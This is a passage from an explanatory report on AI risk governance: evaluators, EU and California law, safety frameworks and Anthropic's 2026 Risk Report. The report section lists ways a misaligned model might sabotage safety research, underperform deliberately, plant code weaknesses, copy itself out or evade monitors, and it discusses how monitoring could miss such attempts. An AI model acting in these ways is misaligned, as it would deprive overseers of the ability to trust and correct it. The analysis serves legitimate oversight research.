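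In the ransomware example, a six-week delay to the AI system would avoid about $9 million of added damage, once. Any larger benefit would have to come from what people did during those weeks, such as repairing the 18,000 problems or testing backups. The benefit also shrinks if competitors keep going, which is why Amodei wants coordination between companies and governments. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, thinks slowing down is not enough. A ban would act on the same link much more strongly, but it would sacrifice far more of AI's benefits and need much stricter enforcement.

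The case for embedded evaluators is that some problems arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the causes of the July Hugging Face attack arose much too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught them. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself, but the attack supports it, since the agents came from an unreleased internal model.

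This proposal has advanced furthest. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. The team normally can't see customer data, privileged legal communications or the models' architecture.

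OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The independence of evaluators is also a concern. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, directly for its evaluations and runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

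The accord covers more companies but specifies less. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the wider industry.

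CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories and the administration agreed on dates on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same day. So a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. Because the standards are the company's own, an auditor can establish that the company follows them, but they may be too weak to reduce the risk.

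None of the three proposals came with an estimate of how much harm it would prevent or how much risk would remain, so nobody can yet calculate their net benefits the way they can for backups. The dates and waiting periods at least make it possible to check whether companies keep their promises.

### What information is worth

Embedded evaluators, audits and laboratory trials mostly produce information. A report doesn't stop an attack, so its value depends on what somebody does differently after reading it:

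Value of information = expected net benefit of deciding after the result − expected net benefit of deciding now

Suppose a buyer in the ransomware example can afford only one measure and thinks there is an even chance that most offenders will switch models. Backups have a net benefit of $16.8 million either way, while bans average about $10 million, so the buyer chooses backups. If a study showed for certain what offenders would do, the buyer could choose bans if they stay, for $19.4 million, and backups if they switch. The average net benefit would then be $18.1 million, so the study is worth at most $1.3 million for each year to which its answer applies.

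A less reliable study may be worth nothing. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time. If it finds that offenders will stay, the expected net benefit of bans rises to $15.7 million, still less than the $16.8 million for backups, so the buyer chooses backups whatever the study finds. At 90% reliability, the finding could change the choice, but the study would be worth only about $0.4 million a year.

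Evaluators' reports likewise have no value for a release decision if the company would release its model whatever they found, though insurers, customers or legislators might still use them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in development decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz similarly complains that testing and auditing currently have no enforcement behind them. Amodei's legislative proposal would partly address this by giving the government authority to block a model that fails independent safety tests.

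Before paying for an evaluation, a buyer can ask which finding would delay a release and who would order the delay. If nobody can answer, the money may be better spent on backups. An inspection can also improve behaviour directly, because staff may take more care if they expect an outsider to read their records. But a weak test can do harm if it reassures people enough that they drop a useful safeguard.

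### Why models can disagree on size and agree on order

If safeguards prevent a sixth of the ransomware damage, bans a fifth and backups two-fifths, then backups prevent the most damage and safeguards the least, whatever the total. One modeller can put the total at $20 million and another at $2 billion, and they can still agree on this order, because changing the total scales all three amounts by the same factor.

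Costs complicate this, because they don't grow with the damage. For total damage D, in millions of dollars, the net benefits are:

- Safeguards: D/6 − 5
- Bans: D/5 − 4
- Backups: 2D/5 − 30

Bans are better than safeguards at any level of damage, and backups are better than bans when the damage exceeds $130 million. The best guesses put the damage at $117 million, which favours bans, but the mean of the earlier simulation was $143 million, which favours backups. Modellers with estimates of $120 million and $140 million would disagree about what to buy first, even though modellers with estimates as far apart as $200 million and $2 billion would rank all three mitigations the same way.

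People who disagree about AI in general can agree on remedies for a similar reason. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with members of the AI Futures Project. The two sides still expected very different futures but agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are worthwhile. These measures are fairly cheap, so they can be justified even if the risk is small.

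Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share a mistake. Two models that leave out switching will both rank bans too high, even if their damage estimates differ widely. The ranking can also change completely when people disagree about the path to harm. Someone who expects criminals to do most of the damage has reason to pay for backups at mid-sized firms, while someone who expects agents to escape from a developer's computers has reason to pay for better monitoring there. Evidence about how often agents get past a developer's controls might settle that disagreement, but more precise figures for ransomware losses would not.

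## Reading the risk models that companies publish

AI developers hold most of the evidence about how often agents get past their controls, so everyone else has to rely largely on what the developers publish. Laws in the European Union and California now require the largest developers to put some of their reasoning in writing.

### What the law requires

Signatories to the EU code write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, model how those scenarios could lead to harm (Measure 3.3), and estimate how likely and severe the harm is. The risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the risk models should inform test design, and signatories must also arrange for independent external evaluators.

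The code repeatedly calls for "state-of-the-art" work. Commitment 1, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, applies the phrase to a signatory's whole safety framework. The code doesn't list the methods that qualify, which lets the standard rise as researchers publish better ones. But the specialists at Jackson and colleagues' workshop could not agree on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company's method falls short.

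Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Summaries often leave out the injuries. The harm must also come from a single incident, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Incidents that count include help with weapons of mass destruction,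 a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information.

The ransomware in the running example would fall outside this definition however common it became, because the definition counts the harm from a single incident and each attack costs only about $2 million. A thousand separate attacks would cost $2 billion and still not qualify. The definition also specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, so a "foreseeable and material" risk could have a probability of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

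The think tank Brookings estimates that California's SB 53 covers five to eight companies. Each must publish a framework that describes how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to block 99% of harmful requests than a promise to use "appropriate safeguards".

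Some companies now have a separate document to show how they comply with the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match SB 53 and the EU code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Readers should check which document contains a promise, because a promise in the voluntary one may not be enforceable. OpenAI applies the legal framework to models it has released, but to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they circumvent oversight. This limit matters because most of the activity in the July attack on Hugging Face came from an internal model.

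Federal law could also weaken SB 53. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Why a capability threshold can't show how far risk falls

Most company frameworks rely on if-then rules, under which the company adds certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. For example, once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company might add classifiers, check users' identities and guard the model's weights more closely.

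Developers have good reasons for this approach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the challenge of "preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". A developer can test a model's capabilities before there are any losses to count. The rule also settles in advance what staff should do. Anthropic adds that safeguards should be proportional, so that developers don't put the heaviest restrictions on models too weak to need them.

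But a company can follow such a rule without knowing what it achieves. The AI provider in the ransomware example could keep a promise to add safeguards and ban accounts even if every criminal then switched to another system and the damage stayed the same. The provider needs a risk model to estimate how far the damage would fall. This is why Stelling and colleagues want companies to justify each pairing of a threshold with safeguards by showing that the residual risk stays below a stated limit.

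A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says it changed the wording to better track the threat it is worried about. That may be right, but without an estimate of the risk under each wording, an outsider can't tell how much more risk the new one allows.

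### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

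| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Risk identification includes building risk models, and risk analysis and evaluation includes setting limits and measuring against them. These two areas have the lowest medians, and they are also where companies have least to learn from each other. A company that wants a chief risk officer can copy the role from a bank, but it has few examples of a good risk model for AI.

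Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. Safeguards against loss of control were often little more than research plans. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, so an outsider can't predict what the company would do.

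Several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors'. The ransomware example shows why this is a problem. If three providers offer equally capable systems and criminals can easily switch between them, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own system would prevent no attacks. But the three systems together still add $77 million of damage a year.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have limits. The scores measure which commitments a company has written down, and are weak evidence of how good the commitments are or whether the company keeps them. A company could raise its score by improving only the document. The criteria rest on an approach to risk management that SaferAI helped develop, so a company that prefers another approach will score badly for that reason alone. The findings about missing limits and vague wording are more reliable than the exact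 percentages, because anyone can check those findings against the companies' texts.

### Risk reports and safety cases

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after finding its old approach increasingly hard to apply. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, it judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. The new policy requires Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all the company's deployed models and the effect of its safeguards. Anthropic published the first one the same month.

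In exchange, the company gave up some firm promises. Mowshowitz relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new policy abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is under control. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Readers therefore learn more about the danger from a Risk Report than they did from the old thresholds, but less about what the company will do if the danger grows.

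A safety case would go further, because the developer would have to argue that its system is safe enough for a particular step before taking it. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases for decisions to develop AI systems as well as to deploy them. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments: the model can't cause the harm, safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to try. As models become more capable, developers can rely less on the first. The other two need evidence about safeguards and the model's tendencies, which is much harder to get.

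If a regulator required safety cases, the burden of proof would shift to the company. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk, while a safety-case rule would require it to persuade someone that the risk is acceptable. That person would need the expertise to judge the case and the authority to reject it. A safety case due at release would come too late for an attack like the one in July, which happened during testing. One due before a training run continues could cover internal models, but the developer would have to predict what the model will be able to do by the end of the run.

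### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of a detailed risk model from a company. It is 186 pages long and covers the AI models that existed on 15 July, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. The main ones are Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. The report has three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

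The report has no separate threat model for cyberattacks, so a case like the ransomware example would not appear in it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but finds the omission odd. Anthropic still cited cyber incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

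In the misalignment scenario, an AI system with extensive access within an organisation interferes with its work or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. Anthropic names eight pathways. The system could hold back its effort on safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt training data to help future misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without supervision. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. These pathways are much more specific than most public warnings, but they end with a higher chance of future harm, so a reader who wants to estimate deaths or financial losses has to work out the remaining steps.

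Anthropic then divides misalignment into types and rates each one in words:

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would people prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

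The layout helps because a reader can question each rating separately, but readers can interpret the words used for the ratings very differently. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that people fail to prevent the catastrophe 30% of the time, the product is 0.3%. Another reader who takes them to mean 5% and 45% gets 2.25% from the same row, more than seven times as much.

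The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. Anthropic has known examples of misalignment to study, and thinks they show models trying too hard to complete a task. It has also deliberately trained models to misbehave across many situations and found the behaviour easy to spot. That is useful evidence about crude misbehaviour, but a model that developed such a tendency by accident might be subtler. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after the attack on Hugging Face.

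Anthropic argues that people would prevent a catastrophe because a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of them where Anthropic has monitors, and catching one would be enough. If a monitor catches each attempt 20% of the time and the model makes ten independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 89%. If all ten exploit the same blind spot, they may succeed or fail together, which would leave the chance at 20%. The argument is also weaker for harm that a single attempt could cause, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately.

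Most of the case depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If this is true, a lack of evidence of severe misalignment is reassuring. If it is false, several of the low ratings lose their support at once, just as the firm's message filter and login check failed together. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations and adds that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also concedes that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect.

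The claim that the eight pathways are sufficient has the least support, because it rests mainly on Anthropic's failure to think of others. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute.

### Who checked it

Claude was one of the reviewers and, according to The Next Web, read an account of an incident that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. An AI reviewer may find contradictions that people miss. But the main worry is that Anthropic's models might conceal their behaviour, and a favourable review from one of them can do little to reduce that worry.

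METR checked two of the three threat models from outside. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers could judge whether the argument is coherent, but could not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

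METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had a stronger basis, because Anthropic also shared extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A model can therefore cross a threshold while the risk remains low, which is another reason to want an estimate of the risk itself.

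Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with the company, which is better evidence that the reviews are independent than approvals are. In May, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public version.

If a company can veto reviews, the published ones are harder to interpret. The public would see only favourable reviews if the company blocked every critical one, but also if reviewers found nothing to criticise. METR says Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, which addresses this concern for that review, but readers can't know about reviews that were never published.

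According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance, has also been able to request a review. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

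The developer has a conflict of interest because it collects the evidence, rates the risk, decides what to redact and sells the product. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026. A rating of "high" three months earlier could have cost Anthropic a lot of money. This doesn't show that the "low" rating was dishonest. Anthropic had just raised the rating, and in August it disclosed the embarrassing fact that 133 million chats with contractors had run without its biological weapons filters. But a company may disclose individual failures honestly and still rate the overall risk too low, so outside reviewers are most useful for checking the overall rating.

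### What to keep secret

Some details in a risk model would help an attacker, such as the exact wording that gets past a classifier. Secrecy also has a cost, because the public can't judge a scenario it can't see, and a company can use the same excuse to hide an embarrassing weakness. One solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail. In the ransomware example, the tiers might be:

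| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The type of attacker and target, the defences, the estimated damage with its range, and how the provider tested its safeguards |
| A regulator | Also the failure rate of each safeguard, records of closed accounts, and commercial information |
| Outside reviewers with full access | Also the methods that defeated the safeguards, and the red team's full transcripts |

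The public would learn that the safeguards cut the success rate from 3% to 2.5%, but not how the remaining criminals get through. A reviewer who has seen everything could say publicly whether the evidence supports the 2.5% figure.

The law already separates some of these readers. The EU code has signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while SB 53 makes companies publish theirs. Anthropic also gave some readers more of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 than others. The public version leaves out text that would increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify revealing it. Technical employees and some outside reviewers could read the removed text, and Anthropic asked the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. METR received five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more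 than two dozen of its questions.

A report should mark whether each redaction hides a method of attack or a commercial secret, because the two deserve different treatment. Publishing a method of attack could hurt people even when the public interest in disclosure is strong, whereas publishing a commercial secret costs the company money, a loss that society may sometimes reasonably ask it to bear. For its November review, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing text. Readers of such a disclosure at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

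### Questions to ask

A reader can apply the scenario checklist to any document of this kind, and can also ask:

- Which models does it cover, on what date, and does it include models in training or internal use?
- What range of probabilities does the company mean by words such as "low"?
- Which assumption would change the most ratings if it were false, and how did the company test it?
- How much harm do the safeguards prevent, and does the estimate allow for users who switch to another model?
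- What will the company do if the risk rises, and who can make it do so?
- Which thresholds or definitions have changed since the last version, and would the models have passed under the old ones?
- What did the company leave out, for what reason, and do the conclusions depend on it?
- Who outside the company saw the full evidence, who paid them, and could the company have stopped them from publishing?
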